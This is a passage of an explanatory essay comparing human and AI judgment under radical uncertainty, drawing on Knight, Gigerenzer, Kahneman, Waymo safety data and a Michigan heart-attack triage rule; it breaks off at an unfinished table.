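# Whether people still judge better than AI under radical uncertainty

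## Radical uncertainty and comparative advantage

Under radical uncertainty, nobody can give a full set of probabilities for the outcomes of a decision, either because nobody can list all the possible outcomes or because they change unexpectedly. Starting a company and responding to a new disease are examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) now matches or beats experts at many tasks, and researchers disagree about whether decisions of this kind are an exception. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks they are. He argues that complex algorithms work best in stable situations with a lot of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Other researchers expect any human advantage to be temporary, and some think it has already gone.

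The answer matters to hospitals, banks and armed forces because they must choose which decisions to hand to AI systems and which to leave to people. Loose vocabulary makes the argument harder to follow. "Uncertainty" can mean several different conditions, and "comparative advantage", a term from economics often used to defend human judgment, has a technical meaning that many people who use it do not intend.

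### Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

Someone who buys one of 500 tickets in a raffle with one prize faces risk. The buyer will either win or lose, and knows that the chance of winning is 1 in 500. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases like this or insurance, where calculation or past statistics show how likely each outcome is. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can collect a group of similar ones and count their outcomes.

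A person faces ambiguity when they can list the possible outcomes but do not know their probabilities. Suppose two friends toss a coin from a joke shop to decide who pays for dinner. The coin may be biased, and neither friend knows which way. Most people would rather bet on an ordinary coin. Pittis, Koundouri and colleagues (2021), in *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds*, argue that this preference is a mistake. Suppose the joke-shop coin's chance of heads could be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.4, and nothing favours one possibility over another. If each gets a weight of one third, the overall chance of heads is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5, the same as for the ordinary coin. Ambiguity of this sort reduces to risk, provided that the list of possibilities is complete.

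Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list all the possible outcomes. A school-leaver choosing what to train for today cannot name all the occupations that will exist at the end of a forty-year working life, let alone give each a probability. John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, said that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, while the copper price twenty years ahead is: "We simply do not know." The economists John Kay and Mervyn King used "radical uncertainty" as the title of a 2020 book. In *Radical uncertainty*, an article on the book, Kay uses the term for uncertainty that neither better information nor a probability distribution can resolve. His example is the coronavirus pandemic. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was.

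The statistician Leonard Savage drew a similar line between "small worlds", such as lotteries, and "large worlds", such as choosing whom to marry. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012) stress that Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it ridiculous to apply that theory to large worlds. Part of the reason is that a Bayesian must begin with a probability for every hypothesis and every possible piece of evidence. On seeing evidence E, the Bayesian changes the probability of a claim A to the probability A already had on the supposition that E was true, or new P(A) = old P(A | E). This works only if E was on the original list of possibilities. Pittis and colleagues give the example of a late nineteenth-century physicist, who had no probability for the bending of light by the sun because nobody had yet conceived of general relativity. The physicist can later extend the list and assign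 new probabilities, but the old probabilities no longer determine the new ones, and there is no longer a guarantee that evidence will gradually remove the effect of a bad starting point.

Writers do not distinguish these terms consistently. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from advanced AI, uses "Knightian uncertainty" where people can list events but cannot assign them probabilities, and "radical uncertainty", a term taken from Kay and King, where people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. Other writers use "Knightian" for both. In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé (2025) dislikes the word "radical" because it makes a routine condition sound exceptional. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces uncertainty that nobody can measure.

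Many economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea that a person can hold a subjective probability for any event, and Milton Friedman later wrote that economists may treat people as if they assigned one to every event. Their best-known argument is the "Dutch book". Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell them both for 1.20 dollars, pay out one dollar whatever the weather, and keep 20 cents. Prices that obey the laws of probability rule out this kind of certain loss. Kay answers that sensible people decline most bets, and that the rational response to uncertainty is generally to say "I don't know". That answer is good for horse races but weaker for a doctor with a patient waiting. Keynes had already conceded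 that the need to act forces practical people to behave as though they had done a proper calculation.

Knight also observed that even when a single decision is too unusual for anyone to attach odds to it, an observer can group many decisions by the same person and see how they turn out. He thought this works only within narrow limits, but researchers can use it to compare a person with an AI system under uncertainty. A score over several hundred unusual questions measures the judgment of the person or system, even if the odds of each event remain unclear. The method fails when decisions are so rare that no record can build up.

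Someone also has to choose which group to place a case in. Bhidé separates one-off questions (will it rain tomorrow?) from questions about a distribution (how many days will it rain next month?), but notes that no sharp line divides them. A doctor can treat an obese patient as an individual with a history or as one of the people above a certain body mass index. How strong statistical methods look depends partly on which description the doctor picks.

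### Judgment, rules and models

"Humans against algorithms" is too coarse a description of most of the evidence, because either side of that contest may stand for several things.

Human judgment means a person's own assessment of a case, however they reach it. Bhidé calls the process imagination, in which people use memories and background beliefs to fill gaps in what they know about the unfamiliar and form an opinion they can act on. Two careful and honest people with different experience may therefore disagree, and more logic will not necessarily settle the disagreement.

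A heuristic is a strategy that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Volz and Gigerenzer describe one named take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through the clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities, and decides on that clue alone. If that clue is that Milan is a regional capital and Modena is not, the person guesses Milan without considering football teams or railway stations. People can follow a heuristic without being able to state it. A heuristic becomes a simple rule when it is written out exactly enough for any person or machine to apply. An example is the investment rule 1/N, which divides money equally among N assets.

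A conventional statistical model estimates its parameters from past cases, using a fixed set of inputs. For 50 assets, Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method for choosing investments needs estimates of 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, one for each pair of assets. The 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the assets, needs none of these estimates.

If 1/N outperformed the Markowitz method, that would show only that one formula works better than another, and a spreadsheet can run both. It would not show that an investor's own judgment is any good. The case for people also requires that they be better at inventing the rule or at seeing where it applies. Volz and Gigerenzer hold something like this, since they define intelligence as knowing which heuristic to use in which situation, but this further claim needs its own evidence.

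Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on vast amounts of text. They can take on tasks that nobody specifically built them for, and their users can describe a case in ordinary words, including odd facts that no statistician would have made into variables. So two common complaints about conventional models, that they use only fixed inputs and that they need many similar past cases for each task, do not apply to LLMs without further argument. LLMs may still fail in strange situations for other reasons.

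### Absolute and comparative advantage

A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better or faster than another party. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task. David Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who winds bobbins faster than an apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because it would take time away from weaving.

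Here is a case with invented numbers, in which an office has two kinds of work.

| One hour's work | Routine assessments | or hard judgment calls | One judgment call costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 routine assessments |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 routine assessments |

The AI system is fifty times faster than the person at routine assessments and ten times faster at judgment calls, so it has the absolute advantage in both. The person still has the comparative advantage in judgment calls, because the office gives up 2 routine assessments when the person makes one and 10 when the AI system does.

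Suppose the office must make five judgment calls in the next hour. If the AI system makes all five, it uses half the hour and completes 50 routine assessments in the rest. The person adds 2, for a total of 52. If the person takes one of the five calls, the AI system needs only 24 minutes for the other four and completes 60 routine assessments. The office completes 8 more assessments by giving one of the hard tasks to the person, even though the person is slower.

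This calculation assumes that the person and the AI system make equally good calls. If the AI system's call is better, giving the call to the person is worthwhile only when the loss in quality matters less than the value of 8 routine assessments. That may well be true for a minor complaint, but it is almost certainly false for a decision on which a life depends.

The gain also disappears when AI time is cheap and plentiful. If the office can rent as many hours of the AI system as it likes, an extra judgment call displaces no routine assessments and costs only six minutes' rent. The person takes an hour to make one call, so an employer who cares only about output will pay no more for that hour than for six minutes of AI time. Restrepo (2025) derives a general result of this kind: in an economy where AI can do all valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power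 needed to reproduce what the worker does.

The economist Noah Smith resists the conclusion in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion). In Smith's example, an hour's appointment is worth 1,000 dollars with an AI doctor and 200 with a human one, but the same computing power would earn 2,000 dollars in electrical engineering. So the AI does engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that this holds however cheap computing becomes, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for AI, which raises the cost of diverting it to lesser ones. But the argument requires that something limit the supply of AI without equally limiting people. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but this did not save them, because the land and care they needed had better uses.

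Smith is writing about jobs across a whole economy, where his argument is strong. It is much less useful to a hospital or a ministry that must decide who makes a particular decision. The institution pays the market price for computing power, and if that price is small compared with the stakes, it will want the better decision. In Smith's example, the patient gets the appointment worth 200 dollars.

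Some decisions cannot be split into parts and traded. A commander either reports an incoming attack or does not, and a surgeon either operates or waits. The time that either party would save is also trivial. Only the quality of the decision counts, so absolute advantage is what matters.

### A provisional advantage

Noahpinion notes that most people who first hear "comparative advantage" take it to mean being better at something. Writing about AI and uncertainty mostly uses the term that way too. The underlying claim is usually about accuracy, and it is clearer without the economics. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared AI models with managers and investors in judging new ventures, cites critics who hold that foresight under deep uncertainty depends on building theories and on tacit knowledge. If they are right, people should judge such cases better than AI, which researchers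 can test without considering opportunity costs.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, list work under Knightian uncertainty among the remaining human comparative advantages, but they too make an absolute claim when they describe it as a former "monopoly". They call it "strictly provisional". They argue that people could act in unfamiliar situations because evolution and experience had given them a working model of the physical and social world. AI developers are now building "world models", which simulate space and physical causes. On their account, an AI agent with a good enough simulator can try out many possible futures and count the results, which turns an unmeasurable uncertainty into a calculable risk. The task then becomes measurable work, and AI takes it over.

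Counting simulated futures is the weak step, because a simulator produces frequencies only for the futures it can generate, and radical uncertainty concerns the ones nobody thought to include. Kay makes the same complaint about repeated simulation in finance, where many different guesses at one quantity do not add up to a probability distribution. Simulated physics may be enough for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it is harder to see how it would help with a new political movement. The objection gives only limited support to the claim that people judge better, because people cannot list the unimagined outcomes either. Catalini and colleagues offer a theoretical model and a forecast but no test, so it would take experiments to find out whether people cope better than AI with what neither foresaw.

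### Three questions

A researcher can test whether a person or an AI system is more accurate alone by giving both the same cases and information and scoring each.

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve the result if they can tell which of its recommendations to change. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer who would get 80 right alone overrides 12 of its recommendations. If 7 of the overrides correct an error and 5 introduce one, the pair gets 92 right. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either alone. If instead 5 overrides correct an error and 7 introduce one, the pair gets 88 right, two fewer than the system alone.

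Accuracy matters in deciding who should have the final say, but it doesn't settle the question. Catalini and colleagues also give people the roles of resolving conflicts between values and taking responsibility for the outcome when something goes wrong, neither of which requires them to forecast better than AI. A society might want an accountable official to have the power to stop a system even if that made decisions less accurate. It would then have to ask how much accuracy it would lose, and whether the official could use the power in practice.

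## Gigerenzer's argument that people stay indispensable

Gigerenzer, a director emeritus of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has spent his career studying how people decide when time and information are short. He bases his case for human judgment on the claim that complex algorithms suit stable situations and people suit uncertain ones. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) calls this the stable-world principle and adds that the human ability to handle uncertainty does not depend on how much data there is.

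Gigerenzer uses the principle to explain why AI has done so well at some things and so badly at others. Chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* have fixed rules, and complex algorithms have done well at all three. Big data helps astronomers make predictions, but it did not predict the financial crisis of 2008 or Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Penguin's summary of his 2022 book, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, describes humans as often the greatest source of uncertainty. The book applies the idea to courts, policing and dating sites.

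### From the principle to the conclusion

The principle is only a claim about where complex algorithms do best, and it would still be true if they also beat people everywhere else by a smaller margin. Gigerenzer's practical advice goes further. In *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Fractal's interview with him about the book, he tells anyone considering AI for an uncertain situation to avoid current applications and solve the problem themselves. That advice depends on four premises.

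| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex algorithms need stability and a lot of data | Their accuracy collapses when conditions change or past cases are few | They stay accurate through a change, or on tasks with few past cases |
| Many important matters, above all human behaviour, are unstable | Patterns from one period or place fail in the next | The same patterns hold for years and in many places |
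| Simple heuristics predict as well or better in unstable matters | They match or beat well-tuned complex models on later cases, or on cases from elsewhere | Well-tuned complex models win on those cases |
| People carry these heuristics and know when to use them | People who choose their own method beat both the complex model and a fixed simple rule | A fixed rule beats the people |

If all four hold, people remain indispensable for decisions in unstable situations. Anyone testing the argument has to decide which situations are unstable before seeing whether people or AI do better. Otherwise a defender can call every task that AI masters "stable" after the fact, and no result could count against the principle.

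One of Gigerenzer's examples shows the argument's appeal. A parent must choose whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. Adding this to the tally gives two river accidents against twelve falls, so the river still looks safer. Any sensible parent would choose the trees, because the crocodile is probably still there. The parent is right to ignore nearly all the data, since it comes from a time when the river had no crocodile.

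### Why ignoring information can help

It sounds paradoxical that a forecaster could do better with less information, but statisticians have a standard explanation. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain if the forecaster could average forecasts from endless samples of the same world, and a crude rule has a lot of it. Variance measures how much the forecasts would change if the forecaster had collected a different sample. A flexible model with many quantities to estimate has a lot of variance because it fits chance features of its sample as well as the real pattern. Noise is the part of the error that no method could predict from the available information, so it is the same for every method and can be left out of the comparison.

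Here are some invented numbers for a simple rule and a flexible model, with squared bias first and variance second.

| | Simple rule | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Ten times as much data | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Ten times as much data, then a sudden change | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 9 + 0.6 = 9.6 |

On the small sample, the simple rule predicts better despite its larger bias. Ten times as much data cuts both variances to a tenth, and the flexible model then predicts much better. When the world changes, the flexible model's squared bias rises from 1 to 9 because the old pattern it learned in detail no longer holds. More data from before the change would not help, since it reduces only the variance.

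The table is based on the assumption that the change doesn't affect the simple rule's bias. That is reasonable for a rule like 1/N, which uses no data and therefore has no variance. Gigerenzer told Fractal that Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings instead of the method that won him a Nobel prize. But if a simple rule relies on one clue and the change makes that clue worthless, the rule's squared bias might rise from 4 to 16.

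The modeller can also throw out the old data and start again. The flexible model then returns to 1 + 6 = 7, against 5 for the simple rule, and takes the lead again once the new sample is about 1.7 times as large as the original small one. So the simple rule keeps its advantage while data from the new world are scarce, and it stays ahead if changes come faster than data can build up. This condition is more exact than "uncertainty" and is measurable in principle.

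Gigerenzer cites evidence that simplicity helps in practice. In a review of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, complexity increased the error by 27 per cent on average. His best-known example is a flu forecasting rule that repeated last week's figure and was more accurate than Google's big-data system.

Noise, rather than an unstable world, may explain some of his other examples. He notes that simple algorithms typically match complex ones at predicting which offenders will reoffend and how families at risk will fare. If the noise in such outcomes is 50, the totals in the second row of the table become 54.1 and 51.6, which would be hard to tell apart in a modest test. The two methods would perform about equally even in a stable world because the records contain little that predicts the outcome, and a person reading the same records would face the same noise.

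### A model between the extremes

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) accept that heuristics sometimes beat standard statistical methods but deny that ignoring information is the reason. They studied tallying, a heuristic that counts the clues in favour of each option and gives every clue the same weight. For example, someone using tallying to predict a football match would compare the teams on league position, the result of their last meeting, home advantage and recent goals, then pick the team that leads on more of the four.

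Ordinary regression instead estimates a separate weight for each clue. Between the two lies a family of models that begin with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that the weights are probably small. In ridge regression, a well-known method of this kind, the modeller chooses the weights w to minimise

(squared error on past cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior, which pulls the weights towards zero and makes them less sensitive to the sample. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the direction of each clue is already known, for example that being higher in the league never makes a team less likely to win. They then proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to one another. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 might shrink to 0.011 and 0.010, and then get even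 closer. Only the relative weights matter for picking a winner, so the model becomes tallying and no longer learns from the data.

Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. Intermediate models did best in all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. In the invented example above, an intermediate model might have a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 2 on the small sample, for a total of 4, compared with 5 for the simple rule and 7 for the flexible model. Parpart and colleagues also found that ordinary regression did better than tallying when both were given the correct direction of each clue, so part of the heuristic's earlier success had come from regression's errors about direction. In a set of house prices, take-the-best did better than regression with 20 training cases but worse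 with 100.

This is a good answer to the claim that less information is better in itself. It is weaker against the stable-world principle, because Parpart and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same datasets. Gigerenzer calls this "out-of-sample" prediction and says it creates a small world. He is interested in "out-of-population" prediction, where, for example, a model from one hospital has to work in another. Also, a Bayesian model is guaranteed to make the best use of its data only if its prior is correct, which nobody can be sure of when the world may change in unforeseen ways.

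Yet his own evidence on that harder test is mixed. In one comparison he describes, researchers trained models of cancer survival on one population and applied them to another. Equal weights did as well as ridge regression and lasso, a similar method, but no better. Simple rules have often beaten ordinary regression, which is easy to beat on small samples. They more typically just match models that already guard against overfitting, though they still have the advantage that people can understand them.

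### Good rules and good judges

The weakest step in the argument is the one from simple rules to people. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) applies the phrase "indispensable guides in a world of uncertainty" to heuristics, not to the people who use them. *Psychological AI* aims to build human heuristics into algorithms. If the programme succeeds, human psychology will remain valuable, but individual people will be less necessary.

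A rule for American courts illustrates the problem. A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial or demand bail, partly based on the risk that the defendant will not return. Researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the most useful features and then rounded their weights to whole numbers. The resulting rule uses only age and earlier failures to appear. A defendant aged 21 to 30 gets 2 points, and one earlier failure adds another 2. With a threshold of 3.5, the rule releases a 25-year-old who has never missed court (2 points) and demands bail from one who has missed once (4 points). Gigerenzer reports that in data on 165,000 cases the rule matched machine-learning models with 64 features and outperformed the judges.

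So the same study supports the claim that simple heuristics are competitive, but counts against the claim that people know when to use them. The judges could have relied on age and past absences, as well as the rest of the file, but they did worse than a sum that a clerk could do on paper. The idea of rounding came from research on how people handle numbers, which makes psychologists useful to algorithm designers but doesn't make a judge's own assessment better than the resulting sum.

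Gigerenzer also cites more favourable evidence from studies of firefighters, military personnel and handball players. Experts in these studies tended to choose the first option that came to mind, and more deliberation tended to add errors. But the studies didn't compare people with machines. He also reports that COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This shows that a complex product can be poor value, but a tie between COMPAS and amateurs is weak evidence that either people or machines judge well.

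Gigerenzer's account of intuition also contains a tension. In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), an interview with LMU, his old university in Munich, he recalls choosing between careers in jazz and academia. He needed intuition because he could not calculate the future, but he adds that intuition works best when a person has a lot of experience in an area. People learn most from experience when similar situations recur, which is also when an algorithm can collect data. In the situations least like anything that has happened before, people have little experience to draw on either.

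### Kahneman's opposite advice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics, drew almost the opposite conclusion from research on human judgment. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he told a conference of economists, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." He saw no reason to set limits on what AI could eventually do.

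Kahneman's main reason was inconsistency, which he called noise. (This differs from the noise in the error formula, which no forecaster can remove.) People shown the same case twice often give two different answers. In a demonstration Kahneman described, researchers ask clinicians to make many predictions, then fit a simple equation to each clinician's judgments without using the actual outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician it imitates. It uses the clinician's opinions about which facts matter, but applies them the same way every time. Where people can't be replaced, Kahneman wanted them to behave more like an algorithm by following a regular, disciplined procedure.

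His point fits the earlier sums. Suppose a person's intuition amounts to the simple rule, which has an error of 4 + 1 = 5 on the small sample, but the person applies it inconsistently. If tiredness, mood and the order of the cases add 3 to the variance, the person's total error is 8, and even the flexible model does better with 7.

In a passage of the 2022 book, reprinted in *From the Page* (Gigerenzer, 2025), Gigerenzer replies that people are supposed to follow AI and wait for it to get smarter, while "the message is never that people need to become smarter as well". This reply is more about freedom and education than accuracy, and someone could accept it while agreeing that an algorithm would make fewer mistakes. In *The rationality wars* he criticises Kahneman's research programme more directly, for measuring people against logic and probability theory, standards he thinks apply only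 in small worlds. That criticism may excuse many supposed biases, such as giving weight to a recent crocodile, but it doesn't excuse inconsistency, because a person who gives two different answers to the same question is wrong at least once in any world.

Gigerenzer and Kahneman disagree less about rules than their slogans suggest. The equation that beat the clinicians was simple, and Kahneman's advice would favour the bail rule as much as it would a neural network. They disagree about whether a person should be free to override the rule. Kahneman's equation cannot use a fact it has no variable for, and Gigerenzer's hopes for human judgment depend on people noticing such facts often enough to make up for their inconsistency.

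### What Gigerenzer thinks of language models

Most of this evidence concerns algorithms built for a single task, but Gigerenzer applies the same reasoning to LLMs. In 2023 he described models such as GPT-4 as basically counting which passages of words follow others, and he told LMU that ChatGPT is "a statistical machine". Early in 2026, in El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he said that LLMs "work by correlations between words; that's not understanding". That April, he discussed their limits in an unstable world again with the podcaster Nathalie Nahai in *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction* (Nahai, 2026).

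"Counting" is a poor description of what an LLM does. Most of the passages that people give it have never appeared before in those words, so there would be nothing to count, and the model has to rely on more general patterns. It is hard to say whether this amounts to understanding, but the answer would not settle whether people or LLMs decide better. Gigerenzer himself quotes a programmer of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, saying that the machine won by sheer speed of calculation. He would answer that chess is stable. To find out whether a lack of understanding matters in unstable situations, researchers would have to compare LLMs with people in them, and *Psychological AI* does not include an LLM in its comparisons.

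LLMs also make the premise about data and stability harder to apply. A tally of accidents doesn't capture what "crocodile" means, but a parent could describe the whole situation to an LLM in a sentence, and nothing in Gigerenzer's example suggests that the LLM would recommend the river. An LLM can also apply 1/N or take-the-best on request. It remains uncertain whether it picks the right heuristic for the situation, and experiments are needed to test this in people too.

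Kahneman, who died in 2024, had little time to comment on LLMs. Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, found one interview, with the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini* in May 2023. Kahneman said in it that ChatGPT, unlike older algorithms, does not give exactly the same answer twice, but he still thought it much less noisy than human judgment.

By 2026 Gigerenzer's defence of people went beyond accuracy. The notes for El Podcast list oversight, judgment and creativity as work for which humans remain essential. The claim about oversight needs support other than the flu and bail examples.

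### The forecast about driverless cars

Gigerenzer drew one checkable forecast from the stable-world principle. Engineers grade automated driving by level. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a Level 4 car needs no human driver, but only within set limits such as certain cities, roads, speeds and weather. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

Gigerenzer writes in the book, "There will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)." A scathing review on the blog Performative Bafflement quotes this sentence, and the reviewer takes it to mean that self-driving cars will never exist, but the words in brackets limit the prediction to Level 5. Gigerenzer expected Level 4 cars, and expected cities to rebuild their streets to give algorithms the predictable surroundings they need, for example with wired highways closed to human drivers. He told Fractal that his reasons for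 ruling out Level 5 were the unpredictability of human drivers and AI's difficulty with uncertainty.

Four years later, driverless taxis are an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The state regulator's count for September was 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

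The cars also crash less than people do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash reports that federal rules require for automated vehicles with police-reported crashes of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which employs all three, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, that is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203.

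The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. In a post on its first 270 million driverless miles, Waymo (2026) reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists.

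Some of this evidence supports Gigerenzer. Waymo's service is Level 4, as he predicted, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures compare the cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones, not careful experts. IIHS also wants better federal data on automated vehicles. The figures show that the cars are safer than people where Waymo operates them, but not how they would perform on an unmapped mountain road in a snowstorm.

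But events have undercut his reasons for the forecast. Waymo did not need wired highways or a ban on human drivers. Its cars share ordinary streets with the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose unpredictability was supposed to be the obstacle, and they injure them less often than human drivers do. A defender could say, probably rightly, that city traffic turned out to be stable enough for AI because pedestrians do the same kinds of thing again and again over millions of miles, even though nobody knows what a particular one will do next. If so, a task can involve unpredictable people and still be suitable for AI, as driving is, though Gigerenzer had counted it as unsuitable.

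The forecast has no end date, so it could be proved wrong but never conclusively confirmed. It could also remain true but become unimportant. If Waymo and its competitors keep extending their maps until they cover nearly all the roads that people use, few passengers will notice that there is still no Level 5 car.

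## A hospital rule that beat doctors and a complex formula

The bail rule has an older counterpart in medicine. In the 1980s, family doctors at a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan had to decide where to put patients who might be having a heart attack. The coronary care unit offered intensive care, but a bed there cost $990 a day, compared with $597 for an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. The results of the original study were less dramatic, and more favourable to the doctors, than the version Gigerenzer and others have often retold, in which a three-question rule beat both the doctors and a statistical formula.

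### The Michigan study

Green and Smith (1988), in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, reviewed the records of 108 patients with suspected acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Twenty-four of them had a heart attack. The doctors had put 97 patients (90 per cent) in the coronary care unit, including at least 73 of the 84 without a heart attack, a false-alarm rate of at least 87 per cent.

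The doctors may have judged the risks better than this suggests. The hospital encouraged them to use the unit for anyone with chest pain, however unlikely a heart attack was. Marewski and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, add that American doctors have good reason to fear lawsuits if they treat a sick patient as healthy. A doctor who sends nearly everyone to intensive care may know that most of them don't need it.

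Green hoped to change this habit with a formula called the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. Another team had developed it using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. That team had considered 57 variables and kept the seven that best predicted ischemia. Four describe the patient's symptoms and history, and three come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity.

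In November 1987, Green described the formula at a departmental conference. The following July, Green and a colleague, David Mehr, began a year-long trial with the residents, the doctors in training who made these decisions. In alternate weeks, residents had pocket cards showing the formula's probabilities. Green and Mehr (1997) report in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* that the cards made no difference. Residents put 57 per cent of patients in the unit in weeks with the cards and 53 per cent in weeks without.

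The trial failed because the residents had already changed how they admitted patients. They had put only 56 per cent of patients in the unit during the six months before the first card appeared, and still put only 64 per cent there in the six months after the trial. Their decisions were now about as accurate as the formula at its best, even when they calculated nothing. In interviews, they could not remember the probabilities on the cards but could list the findings they were based on. Green and Mehr think the residents had learned which facts to look at and had stopped paying attention to others that only seemed informative.

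The researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as the turnover of residents between the two periods. But private doctors at the same hospital, who had not attended the conference, kept using the unit about as much as before. In an editorial in the same issue, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) gives some of the credit to the informal feedback that residents received over many months.

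### Three questions and an invented patient

The famous rule appears only in the discussion at the end of the 1997 study. Green and Mehr wanted to show how a doctor could match the formula without arithmetic, and they gave this as one possible way:

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike of each heartbeat? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
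2. If not, is chest pain the patient's chief complaint? If it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary monitored bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of the formula's other findings? If so, the patient goes to the unit. If not, the patient gets an ordinary monitored bed.

Imagine a 58-year-old farmer who comes to hospital because of chest pain. He has taken nitroglycerin for chest pain before, but he has never had a heart attack and his ECG is normal. The answer to the first question is no, and to the second, yes. The answer to the third is also yes, because of the nitroglycerin, so he goes to the unit.

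The formula takes more work. A patient with none of the seven findings has a probability of ischemia just under 4 per cent, which is the same as odds of 0.041 to 1. Each finding multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Chest pain multiplies them by 2.7, having it as the chief complaint by another 2.0, and past use of nitroglycerin by 1.7. The farmer's odds and probability are therefore:

odds = 0.041 × 2.7 × 2.0 × 1.7 ≈ 0.38

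probability = 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 27 per cent

Someone still has to decide whether 27 per cent is high enough to send the farmer to the unit. Green and Smith thought most patients below 50 per cent could safely stay out of it, and with that cut-off he would get an ordinary bed. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, he would go to the unit.

The rule and the formula also rank some patients differently. Without the nitroglycerin, the formula would give the farmer a probability of 19 per cent, and the rule would give him an ordinary bed. A patient whose only finding is a raised ST segment has a lower probability, 17 per cent, but the rule sends that patient straight to the unit. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) report in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that the hospital had two patients with an ST change and none of the rule's other signs during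 the trial year, and that neither had a heart attack.

Woike and colleagues report that 33 of the 89 patients in the trial year had an ST change, and 13 of these had a heart attack. Another 17 reached the unit through the third question, and 2 of them had a heart attack. There were 15 heart attacks in all, so the rule missed none. The residents' own decisions about the same patients can be compared with the rule's.

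| | Heart attack patients sent to the unit | Other patients sent to the unit |
|---|---|---|
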